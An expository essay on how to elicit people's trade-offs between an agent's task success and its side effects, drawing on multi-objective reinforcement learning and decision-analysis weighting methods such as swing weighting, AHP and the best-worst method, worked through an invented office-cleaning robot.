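# Eliciting how people trade off task success against side effects for safe agents

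## An agent with one task and several side effects

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or offering them choices. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when several aims compete, have practised it for decades, and designers of artificial agents now face the same problem. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. In doing so, it usually changes other things too. For example, a controller that runs a dam for maximum electricity may leave farmers downstream short of water. A side effect is a change that the agent causes, that is not part of its task, and that someone minds. Avoiding side effects tends to make the agent less successful at its task. How much success is worth giving up depends on the people who live with the results, so studying the agent alone cannot settle it.

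In an invented example, a robot cleans an office building at night. Depending on how it works, it cleans 40 to 60 rooms a night, breaks 0 to 4 objects a month and blocks people's way 0 to 20 times a month. An objective is one thing on which people judge the agent, either the task or a kind of side effect to keep low, so the robot has three objectives. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and the robot has three to choose from. The careful policy cleans 50 rooms a night and breaks 1 object a month, the moderate policy cleans 56 and breaks 2, and the fast policy cleans 60 and breaks 4. All three block people equally often, so blocking does not affect the choice.

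The owner would accept 5 fewer clean rooms a night in return for one fewer broken object a month. This is the owner's exchange rate, the amount of one objective that a person would give up for one unit of another.

### From one reward to a list of rewards

Many agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, a single number that measures progress towards the goal. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that produces a high total reward, often counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones. To train the cleaning robot this way, a designer has to decide in advance how many points to give for a clean room and how many to deduct for a broken cup.

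Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with a list, one entry per objective. A clean room adds 1 to the first entry and a broken cup subtracts 1 from the second, so higher is better in every entry. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of a policy as the expected sum of these lists over time, entry by entry. The value is therefore also a list, and two lists can't always be ranked, since the careful policy may break fewer cups while the fast policy cleans more rooms.

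Some policies can be compared without knowing anyone's preferences. If a fourth policy cleaned 50 rooms and broke 3 objects, the moderate policy would clean more rooms and break fewer objects, so nobody would have a reason to choose the fourth. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The careful, moderate and fast policies are all Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. Choosing among them requires more information.

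Scalarisation combines the list into one number. The simplest version is a weighted sum. Using the owner's exchange rate, a policy's value in rooms is the number of rooms cleaned minus 5 times the number of objects broken. The moderate policy scores highest at 56 − 10 = 46 rooms, compared with 50 − 5 = 45 for the careful policy and 60 − 20 = 40 for the fast policy.

The best choice depends on the owner's exchange rate. At a rate of k rooms per object, careful beats moderate when 50 − k is greater than 56 − 2k, which is true when k is above 6. Fast beats moderate when 60 − 4k is greater than 56 − 2k, which is true when k is below 2.

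| Policy | Rooms a night | Objects broken a month | Value at 1 room per object | Value at 5 | Value at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 1 | 49 | 45 | 43 |
| Moderate | 56 | 2 | 54 | 46 | 42 |
| Fast | 60 | 4 | 56 | 40 | 32 |

The robot's motors, sensors and learning algorithm are the same in all three value columns. Only a fact about its owner changes, and the best policy changes with it. Some mistakes about that fact matter more than others. If the true value is 5, a designer who guesses 3 still chooses the moderate policy, but one who guesses 7 chooses the careful one.

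A weighted sum cannot represent every reasonable preference. Suppose the moderate policy cleaned only 52 rooms, still with 2 breakages. It would remain Pareto-optimal, but no exchange rate would select it, because it beats the careful policy only if avoiding a breakage is worth fewer than 2 rooms and beats the fast policy only if avoiding one is worth more than 4. An owner might still want it if two breakages a month were acceptable but four breakages or only 50 rooms were not. Letting the robot vary its behaviour at random would partly solve this problem. Running the careful policy on two nights in three and the fast one on the third gives, on average, 53.3 rooms and 2 breakages, which is better than the weakened moderate policy. Hayes and colleagues note that such mixtures are sometimes unacceptable, as when the choice is between medical treatments and patients would object to a lottery.

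Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much this matters in a small game. A submarine collects treasure, the richer treasures lie farther away, and the submarine loses a point for every step. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a front with the unfavourable shape just described. Learning with a weighted sum, repeated for eleven different weightings, ended with two of the ten, the nearest treasure and the richest. A rule that scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point ended with three. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps the lists separate while it learns, found nine. In a second, larger game with three objectives, the weighted sum did better than the shortfall rule, and Pareto Q-learning could not run because it has to store values for every combination of situation and action. How much is lost by using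 a weighted sum thus depends heavily on the shape of the front, which designers seldom know beforehand.

One can score a policy's average results, or score each run separately and average the scores. The two methods agree when the score is a weighted sum, but may not agree for other combinations. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, for whom an early day makes up for a late one if the employer is relaxed, but not if the employer fines every late arrival. Similarly, an owner who finds four breakages in one month intolerable will still object to them if another month has none and the average is two.

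### Who supplies the exchange rate, and when

Designers usually decide how to combine the rewards before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, trains a search agent on a reward between 0 and 1 for the quality of the final answer, plus 0.25 times a second reward, on the same scale, for progress in finding the right material. A perfect answer therefore always outscores a worthless one, even if the worthless one came from a better search. To help choose the coefficient, the designers applied several candidates to 3,840 saved attempts and checked how each one changed the ranking of those attempts. Because the second reward is a training aid and doesn't measure harm to anyone, it matters little whether users would endorse 0.25. Their endorsement would matter more for a coefficient on broken objects.

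Where the stakes are higher, designers often proceed by trial and error. They assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process because the designer sees only the policies that the attempted numbers produce and may miss a better one. They cite two studies of an industrial clutch that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the aims and found some policies better than the original ones. The effect of changing a number is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity produced. Hayes and colleagues also object that an engineer who sets the penalty for a flood is making a decision that belongs to the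 government responsible for the reservoir.

Alternatively, the agent can learn several policies, and users can reveal their preferences later. For the cleaning robot, three policies are enough to cover every possible exchange rate between rooms and breakages. The owner can look at the three pairs of numbers and pick one without stating a rate. If the owner trades the two off at a constant rate, picking the moderate policy implies a rate between 2 and 6 rooms per object.

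Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company for which this arrangement makes sense. The company can carry on as usual, or it can send most of its workforce to explore for new deposits and risk breaching its supply contracts. It knows what the contractual penalty would be, but not how much a breach would damage its reputation. The agent therefore learns the best policy for each of many possible estimates of that damage, and the managers compare the policies and choose one.

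An agent can store such policies separately, or it can learn a single policy that takes the user's weights as an extra input. (What a weight means depends on the scale of each objective.) *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies the single-policy design to humanoid robots, so a user can change the robot's behaviour after training by changing the weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does something similar for trucks, where the objectives are safety, time and energy.

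Keeping the choice open creates technical problems. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents one that arises in some training methods, which try to get more out of each attempt by replacing the trade-off that was asked for with the one the agent actually achieved. A simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, so its early attempts all achieve much the same narrow trade-off. After enough of these replacements, the algorithm trains on a small cluster of preferences instead of the full range. A cleaning robot with this fault would have hardly trained for some of the settings on its dial. Most existing work also handles only two to four objectives, according to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. That is enough for the cleaning robot, but not for a household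 with a dozen distinct worries.

### One reward or several

Some researchers disagree that the objectives need to stay separate. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward. They give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would have to develop perception, memory, motor control and even some social skill to keep the kitchen clean. Their main hypothesis is about where abilities come from, but two of their side remarks are more relevant to trade-offs. They say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that multi-objective learning is a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

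For the cleaning robot the first remark is plainly correct. Rooms minus 5 times breakages is a single reward, and an agent that maximises it will settle on the moderate policy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how far this extends. They start from a person's preferences over possible histories of events, including gambles between histories, and prove that a single reward of the usual kind can express those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

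- The person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- A preference between two options survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Placing the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event.

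Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. In their account, problems come from particular kinds of preference, not from having several objectives. For example, a firm limit on one objective can violate the third and fourth conditions. The first condition is also more restrictive than it looks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a single reward rules out goals that cannot be compared with each other.

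Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing it, but the algorithm takes the person's preferences as input, so someone still has to find out that the owner's rate is 5.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied directly to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They grant that one reward suffices for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They reverse the argument about generality, since methods for lists of rewards also handle a single reward, which is a list of length one, but methods for a single reward don't handle longer lists. They also repeat the mathematical point about weighted sums and add that a strict order of priority among objectives has no single-number equivalent. Their practical arguments seem to me more important for safety, and the first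 is about adaptation.

An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch policies as soon as its owner's priorities change, while one trained only on their combined score has to learn again.

Keeping objectives separate also makes an agent's choices easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it ran into a vase. An agent with one combined reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451, whereas an agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or judged it correctly but gave it too much weight. These faults need different remedies, and only the second involves the exchange rate.

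Separate objectives also make it easier to notice when a trade-off is unfamiliar. In their reply to Silver, Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks its uncertainty about the desired trade-off could refer the decision to a person or shut down safely, if there is time.

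A commenter on an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who favour several objectives on safety grounds, argues that any rule for combining the objectives into one number results in ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter allows two exceptions, which are that a person can inspect the list of objectives and can change the rule while the agent is running. This seems about right. For an owner with a constant and known exchange rate, separate objectives would not improve the cleaning robot's behaviour. They help when the rate is unknown, disputed or likely to change.

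Advocates of a single reward have since moved somewhat closer to this position. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a 2025 proposal by Silver and Richard Sutton in which a neural network takes the agent's interactions with both its user and its environment as input and outputs one reward. The network could select or combine signals differently depending on what the user wants. The agent would still maximise a single number, but how that number is calculated would depend on information from the user, much as the choice among the robot's three policies does.

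Even when the objectives are kept in a list, someone still has to compare them. Smith and colleagues call this one of the unsolved problems of their approach, because one objective may dominate the rest unless someone puts them on suitable relative scales. The cleaning robot's list might include dozens of rooms but only one or two breakages. Simply adding up the list would treat a broken object as no worse than a missed room, so the robot would work fast despite the breakages.

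## What a weight means and how people are asked for one

Decision analysts put objectives on a common scale in two steps. They convert the levels of each objective into numbers that run from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. Then they give each objective a weight, which is the share of total value that comes from moving it all the way from worst to best. The value of an option x is

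v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's level on objective i, vᵢ converts that level into a number between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight. The weights sum to 1. This formula is the additive value function. An option with the worst level of everything scores 0, and one with the best level of everything scores 1.

An objective's range is the distance from its worst level to its best. The robot's worst level for rooms is 40 and its best is 60, so if every extra room is worth the same, 50 rooms score 0.5 and 56 score 0.8. If every breakage is equally bad, 1 breakage scores 0.75, 2 score 0.5 and 4 score 0. Suppose the owner's weights are 0.4 for rooms, 0.4 for breakages and 0.2 for blocking. Blocking adds the same amount to every policy's score, so we can leave it out. The careful policy then scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.50, the moderate policy scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52, and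 the fast one scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.40. An exchange rate of 5 rooms per object put them in the same order.

The conversion need not be linear. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British government handbook, gives the example of a fictional crisis-response service where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To draw such a curve, an analyst asks which level splits the range into two equally valuable improvements, scores it 0.5, and then splits each half the same way. A robot owner who found a fourth breakage especially annoying might say that going from 4 breakages to 3 is as good as going from 3 to 0, so 3 breakages would score 0.5.

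### When values can be added

Adding up separate scores makes sense only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent. This means that, for any group of objectives, the owner's ranking of the possible combinations within the group stays the same whatever fixed levels the other objectives take. According to *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021), with three or more objectives and under some technical assumptions, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. For given ranges, there is then only one correct set of weights.

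The condition fails if a broken object matters more when it blocks an exit. Suppose the owner would give up 5 rooms to avoid a breakage if the robot never blocked people. If it blocked them 20 times a month, debris would often lie in the only clear route to an exit, and the owner would give up 8 rooms. The careful policy beats the moderate one at any rate above 6 rooms per breakage, so the owner would want the moderate policy when blocking is rare and the careful one when it is frequent. No additive function can represent this, because its blocking term adds the same amount to both policies and cannot reverse their order.

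With only two objectives, no third can interfere, and additivity instead requires trade-offs at different levels to be consistent with each other. Suppose a fall from 60 rooms to 55 exactly offsets a drop from 4 breakages to 3, and also a drop from 2 to 1. If a fall from 50 rooms to 46 offsets the drop from 4 to 3, additivity requires that it also offset the drop from 2 to 1. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a house buyer whose preferences break this kind of rule. After buying a cheap house, the buyer can afford parties and values extra space, but after buying an expensive one, the extra space only means more cleaning.

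Failures of additivity tend to show up in an interview when someone refuses to state a trade-off because "it depends". The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore this answer, and recommends revising the list of objectives before trying a more complicated formula. Morton gives the example of a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but does not much care about having both. Replacing the two with a single objective, facilities for exercise, solves the problem. The robot's owner could likewise count obstructed exits as one objective and breakages elsewhere as another. Pöyhönen (1998) observes in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that most analysts assume additivity without checking it.

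Preferential independence guarantees that an additive function exists, but the usual ways of finding it rely on a further assumption. Smith and Dyer, who debate this point in their paper, imagine a person who values a life at its quality, multiplied by the square root of its length and by a factor for consumption. Preferential independence holds here because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks this person for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the answer will probably be 0.6. But the correct midpoint for the additive function is about 0.45, because a person with 50 years to live would give up 40 of them to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.45, or to raise it from 0.45 to 1. Using 0.6 instead can put the options in the wrong order.

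According to Dyer, almost nobody asks the correct form of the question, because it is so hard to answer. Analysts instead assume difference independence, meaning that an improvement on one objective is equally large whatever the levels of the others. For the robot's owner, going from 2 breakages to 1 would have to be as big an improvement at 40 rooms as at 60.

Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, was less worried. As long as more of an objective is always better, or always worse, Edwards expected a weighted sum of straight lines to come very close to more complicated value functions. But Edwards added that, if independence fails, the approximation gets worse when options that do well on one objective do badly on another, as the serious contenders in a choice usually do. The robot's three policies fit this pattern. Edwards's reassurance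 is therefore weakest for choices among Pareto-optimal policies.

### Importance, weight and exchange rate

People use the word "importance" for a general attitude to a goal, for a weight and for an exchange rate. Someone who says that safety matters more than cleanliness is expressing a general attitude, without referring to any particular amount of either. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would not take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. Similarly, Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, points out that paying staff correctly is vital to a company, yet most Western companies would gain little from improving because they already do it well.

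A weight depends on the range of outcomes among the available options. If the options differ only slightly in safety, safety can deserve a small weight even from someone who cares about it more than anything else. For this reason, Morton considers the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed. Someone can answer how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives on average.

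An exchange rate compares single units instead of whole ranges. It is one form of what Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls a value trade-off. Morton also describes weights as "exchange rates", but these are between rescaled objectives, while the rate of 5 rooms per object is between natural units.

Converting a weight into an exchange rate requires the ranges. When the value functions are straight lines, one unit of an objective is worth its weight divided by its range. Writing R for the range, the number of rooms worth giving up to avoid one broken object is

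k = (w_broken / R_broken) ÷ (w_rooms / R_rooms) = (0.4 / 4) ÷ (0.4 / 20) = 5.

| Objective | Worst to best | Weight | Value of one unit | Equivalent in rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms cleaned a night | 40 to 60 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Objects broken a month | 4 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Blockings a month | 20 to 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The calculation also works in reverse. The ratio of the two weights is k × R_broken / R_rooms, or 5 × 4 / 20 = 1. So equal weights for rooms and breakages mean that 20 rooms are worth as much as 4 objects. An owner who took them to mean that one room is worth one object would be wrong by a factor of five.

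If the value function is curved, the exchange rate varies along the range and the formula gives only an average. With the same weights, the owner who was especially annoyed by the fourth breakage values avoiding it at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 10 rooms. Avoiding the other three is worth another 10 rooms in total, or about 3.3 each if the value function is straight over that stretch.

A weight, unlike an exchange rate, depends on the range of levels under consideration. Other things being equal, a wider range calls for a larger weight, as Fischer (1995) explains in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Much of the difference between elicitation procedures is in how clearly they present the range to people.

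### Direct rating and SMART

In direct rating, a person divides 100 points among the objectives. The person can instead give each objective any number, as participants did in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997). The analyst then divides each number by the total. An owner who gave rooms 40 points, breakages 40 and blocking 20 would get the weights in the table.

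This is quick, but it assumes that people have the full range of each objective in mind and mean the ratios between their numbers literally. Either assumption may be wrong. Pape notes that people may understand a 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 differently unless someone explains what it stands for. An owner who gives breakages 40 points may just be expressing a general dislike of breakages.

Edwards's Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART) is a more structured way to ask for the ratios. The person ranks the objectives by importance and gives the least important one 10 points. The person then works up the list, giving each objective points according to how many times as important it is as the lowest one. Starting at 10 instead of 1 lets people make fine distinctions in whole numbers. Each new answer is also a check on the earlier ones. If one objective has 20 points and another has 80,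 the person should agree that the first is a quarter as important as the second, and can revise the numbers if not. The analyst then divides each objective's points by the total to get its weight. With 10 points for blocking and 20 each for rooms and breakages, the robot's weights are again 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

Edwards designed SMART for busy officials and avoided asking them to choose between imaginary options. In Edwards's experience, answers to such questions were unreliable, and the questions bored people into rejecting the whole process or accepting whatever answer the sequence of questions suggested. Edwards also recommended keeping the list of objectives short, because minor objectives on a long list get weights close to zero, and considered eight objectives plenty and fifteen too many.

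SMART's weak point is again the word "importance". Edwards wrote that respondents usually need careful instruction to understand that their points must reflect changes in desirability on the rescaled objectives. In the version that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen describe, people rank the changes from each objective's worst level to its best, instead of ranking the objectives, which makes SMART similar to swing weighting.

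### Swing weighting

Swing weighting makes the range part of the question. The person imagines an option with the worst level of every objective and decides which one to move to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then chooses the next most valuable swing, scores it relative to the first, and continues until every objective has a score. In Morton's version, a fairy godmother offers to improve a house but doesn't know how many wishes she can grant. The buyer's first wish is to cut the price from £220,000 to £120,000, which scores 1. Moving the house from the outermost zone to the centre scores 0.85, enlarging it from 500 to 700 square feet 0.5, and giving it character 0.3. Dividing each score by the total of 2.65 gives weights of about 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

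For the robot, the starting point is 40 rooms a night, with 4 broken objects and 20 blockings a month. The owner values going from 40 rooms to 60 as much as going from 4 breakages to none, and scores both at 100. Ending the blockings is half as valuable and scores 50. The scores total 250, so the weights are 100/250 = 0.4, 100/250 = 0.4 and 50/250 = 0.2. The analyst can check the weights by asking the owner a new question. They imply that eliminating all breakages is exactly as good as cleaning 10 more rooms and eliminating all blockings, since 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2. If the owner disagrees, at least one of the scores needs to be reconsidered.

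The Government Analysis Function recommends this method and suggests having people rank the swings before scoring them, because rankings tend to be more repeatable than scores. The range can be narrower than the full range of what is possible. Pape, working on staff management, defined each swing as the improvement from an average organisation to one in the top 10 per cent, so that all participants would picture a similar, realistic change.

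Swing weighting assumes that "half as valuable" means something. An observer can see which of two improvements a person chooses, but no single choice reveals that one is twice as good as the other. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who would respond to a question about strength of preference by asking what the question meant. Dyer answers that most people are quite willing to make such comparisons. Their willingness shows that the question is usable, but it doesn't prove that their answers are as precise as the numbers used to express them.

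### The trade-off procedure

In the trade-off procedure, people choose between pairs of imaginary options instead of judging the size of an improvement. The options in a pair differ on only two objectives, and the analyst adjusts one level until the person finds the options equally good. For the robot, one option is 60 rooms with 2 broken objects. The other has no broken objects, and the analyst lowers its number of rooms from 60 until the owner no longer prefers either option, which happens at 50 rooms. The owner would therefore give up 10 rooms to avoid 2 breakages, or 5 rooms per object.

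To find the weights, the analyst sets the two values equal:

w_rooms × 1 + w_broken × 0.5 = w_rooms × 0.5 + w_broken × 1

Subtracting the smaller terms from both sides leaves 0.5 w_rooms = 0.5 w_broken, so the two weights are equal. In a second question, the owner compares 60 rooms and 20 blockings with 50 rooms and no blockings, with breakages the same in both. If the owner is indifferent, the weight on blocking is half the weight on rooms. Because the weights sum to 1, they are 0.4 for rooms, 0.4 for breakages and 0.2 for blocking. In general, n objectives require n − 1 such indifferences.

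The calculation uses the value functions, so the analyst has to know them beforehand. In Morton's example, a buyer compares a small house at £120,000 with a large one at £220,000 and finds them equally good once the price of the small one rises to £180,000. On the buyer's curved value function for price, that rise removes half of the price range's total value, so size gets half the weight of price. If the value function were a straight line, the same answer would give size 0.6 of the weight of price. The trade-off procedure therefore still depends partly on the judgements about strength of preference that analysts normally use to draw the curves. It also depends on the sort of imaginary choice that Edwards wanted to avoid.

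A related approach expresses everything in one unit. Smith and Dyer describe a doctor who is indifferent between a $100,000 job in Los Angeles and an equally prestigious $120,000 job in Ann Arbor, so the doctor values being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor at $20,000. Adding up such amounts is straightforward only if they do not change with the salary. Similarly, expressing a policy's value in rooms cleaned, subtracting 5 for each broken object, assumes that the owner is willing to give up 5 rooms per object whether the robot cleans 60 rooms or only 45.

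### Pairwise ratios and the best-worst method

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, the person compares every pair of objectives, decides which is more important and states by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. Each odd number comes with a description: 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. The analyst arranges the ratios in a square table and usually calculates its principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. If the owner rates rooms and breakages as equal and each as twice as important as blocking, the table is:

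| | Rooms | Breakages | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Breakages | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blocking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix of comparisons by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, which have the same proportions, so 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 form an eigenvector of the matrix and are the weights. When the answers contradict each other, the eigenvector is a compromise between them.

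AHP assumes that the words correspond to the right ratios. If the owner called rooms and breakages "strongly" more important than blocking, each ratio would be 5 and the weights about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tried a scale on which "strongly" stands for 2.33. On that scale the same answers give weights of about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which roughly doubles the weight on blocking. The usual AHP question also does not mention ranges. MACBETH, a procedure that Morton describes, also uses verbal answers but applies them to swings. The person describes differences in value with words from "very weak" to "extreme", and software looks for numbers that fit.

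Comparing every pair of n objectives takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 3 for the robot but 66 for a household with twelve objectives. Rezaei (2015), in *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*, proposed asking fewer questions. The person picks the most important objective (the best) and the least important (the worst), then compares the best with each of the others and each of the others with the worst, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Twelve objectives then need 21 comparisons. Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, argue that looking at the objectives from opposite ends also counteracts anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial reference point.

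A computer then searches for the weights that minimize the largest discrepancy between their ratios and the answers. Suppose the owner picks rooms as the best objective and blocking as the worst. If the owner says that rooms and breakages are equally important and that each is twice as important as blocking, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 fit perfectly. If the owner instead says that rooms are 4 times as important as blocking but keeps the other two answers, the answers conflict. The best compromise is about 0.51 for rooms, 0.35 for breakages and 0.14 for blocking, and every ratio differs from its answer by about 0.45. This remaining discrepancy measures how inconsistent the answers are.

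A perfect fit, however, shows only that the answers agree with each other. Brunelli and colleagues acknowledge that the original best-worst questions concern relative importance, whereas the additive value function requires how much of one objective can substitute for another. Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022), in *Best-worst tradeoff method*, therefore have the person consider the ranges before making the comparisons. The robot's owner would compare going from 40 rooms cleaned to 60 with going from 20 blockings to none, instead of saying how much more important cleaning is than keeping the way clear.

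## How weights should follow the range of outcomes, and often do not

Showing people the ranges helps only if their weights then change with the ranges. How much the weights should change follows from the definition of a weight. Write uᵢ for the value of one unit of objective i and Rᵢ for its range. If the value functions are straight lines, moving the objective from its worst level to its best is worth uᵢRᵢ, so its weight is

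wᵢ = uᵢRᵢ / Σ uⱼRⱼ

An exchange rate is a ratio between two of the u's, so it stays the same as long as the owner's preferences do. Now suppose the range of one objective becomes T times as wide. Its swing is then worth T times as much, while the other swings are worth what they were before. The new weight is

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

and each of the other weights is its old value divided by the same denominator. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, derive this rule without assuming straight lines. In their version, T compares the two ranges by their value to the owner. If the owner minded each further breakage less than the one before, T would be less than 3 when the number of possible breakages tripled.

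Suppose the robot's designers add an early policy to the list, which cleans 45 rooms a night, breaks 12 objects a month and blocks people as often as the others. Nobody would choose it, because the careful policy cleans more rooms and breaks far fewer objects. But adding it raises the worst level of breakages from 4 to 12, so T is 3. The correct weight for breakages rises from 0.4 to 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The weight for rooms falls to 0.4 / 1.8, about 0.22, and the weight for blocking falls to 0.2 / 1.8, about 0.11. The exchange rate is still 5 rooms per object.

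If an owner keeps the weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the implied rate is now (0.4 / 12) ÷ (0.4 / 20) = 1.67 rooms per object. Without the constant amount for blocking, the three serious policies score as follows.

| Policy | Breakages from 0 to 4, original weights | Breakages from 0 to 12, corrected weights | Breakages from 0 to 12, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
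| Moderate | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the corrected weights, the moderate policy still beats the fast one, 0.73 to 0.67. The fast policy wins under the original weights, even though the owner's opinion of rooms and breakages has not changed and the owner would immediately reject the only new option. Failing to change a weight enough when the range of its objective changes is called range insensitivity.

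### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people follow the rule. They asked 24 psychology students to use SMART to evaluate flats and sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each described on six objectives. The students then repeated both evaluations with a different range for one objective, such as the number of break-ins near the flat. They had instructions to take ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure, which left 20 students and 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction, and 5 stayed the same.

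The required changes were typically only 0.01 to 0.05, so random variation in the answers could have hidden a weak response to the range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a second experiment with 69 students and a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in how heavy they were and in fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The experimenters said they gave fuel economy twice the weight of the other objective, then asked what should happen to the weights if every car's mileage doubled. Under the rule, the weights should change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.8 and 0.2. In one group of 34 students, 24 said nothing should change and 5 gave the exact answer. Students in the other group had to say whether fuel economy should count for more or less, and about two-thirds of the usable answers were "less".

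The car problem has a weakness. Over 600 miles, a car that does 30 miles to the gallon uses 40 gallons fewer than one that does 10, but a car that does 60 uses only 20 gallons fewer than one that does 20. A student thinking about fuel bills therefore had a good reason to lower the weight, even though the experimenters' scores treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable. This might explain some of the answers in the second group, but not why 24 students in the first group wanted no change at all.

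Later researchers measured the size of the error. In von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, people gave weights for the same objectives over different ranges. The measure that came out of this work, the range sensitivity index, is 0 if a weight does not change and 1 if it changes by the right amount. It uses the odds of a weight, which are w / (1 − w):

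index = (new odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

The old odds for breakages are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and the correct new odds are 0.67 / 0.33 = 2. If an owner raises the weight to only 0.5, the new odds are 1. The odds have risen by 0.33 instead of the required 1.33, so the index is 0.33 / 1.33 = 0.25.

Von Nitzsch and Weber compared direct judgements of the ratios between weights with a regression procedure, which infers the weights statistically from people's judgements of whole options. Under both methods, the weights changed less than the rule requires, though the regression procedure came closer. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that Von Nitzsch and Weber's index values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

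In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer compared direct importance ratings, swing weighting and the trade-off procedure in two experiments. Direct ratings were insensitive to the range. Swing and trade-off weights responded to it, but less than they should have. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights. Fischer suggests that people take ranges into account to the extent that the question makes them compare an improvement on one objective with an improvement on another. Asking people to rate the importance of safety doesn't require that comparison.

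However, the trade-off procedure gave more weight to the most important objective than the other two methods did, so its higher index doesn't prove that its weights were closer to what people wanted.

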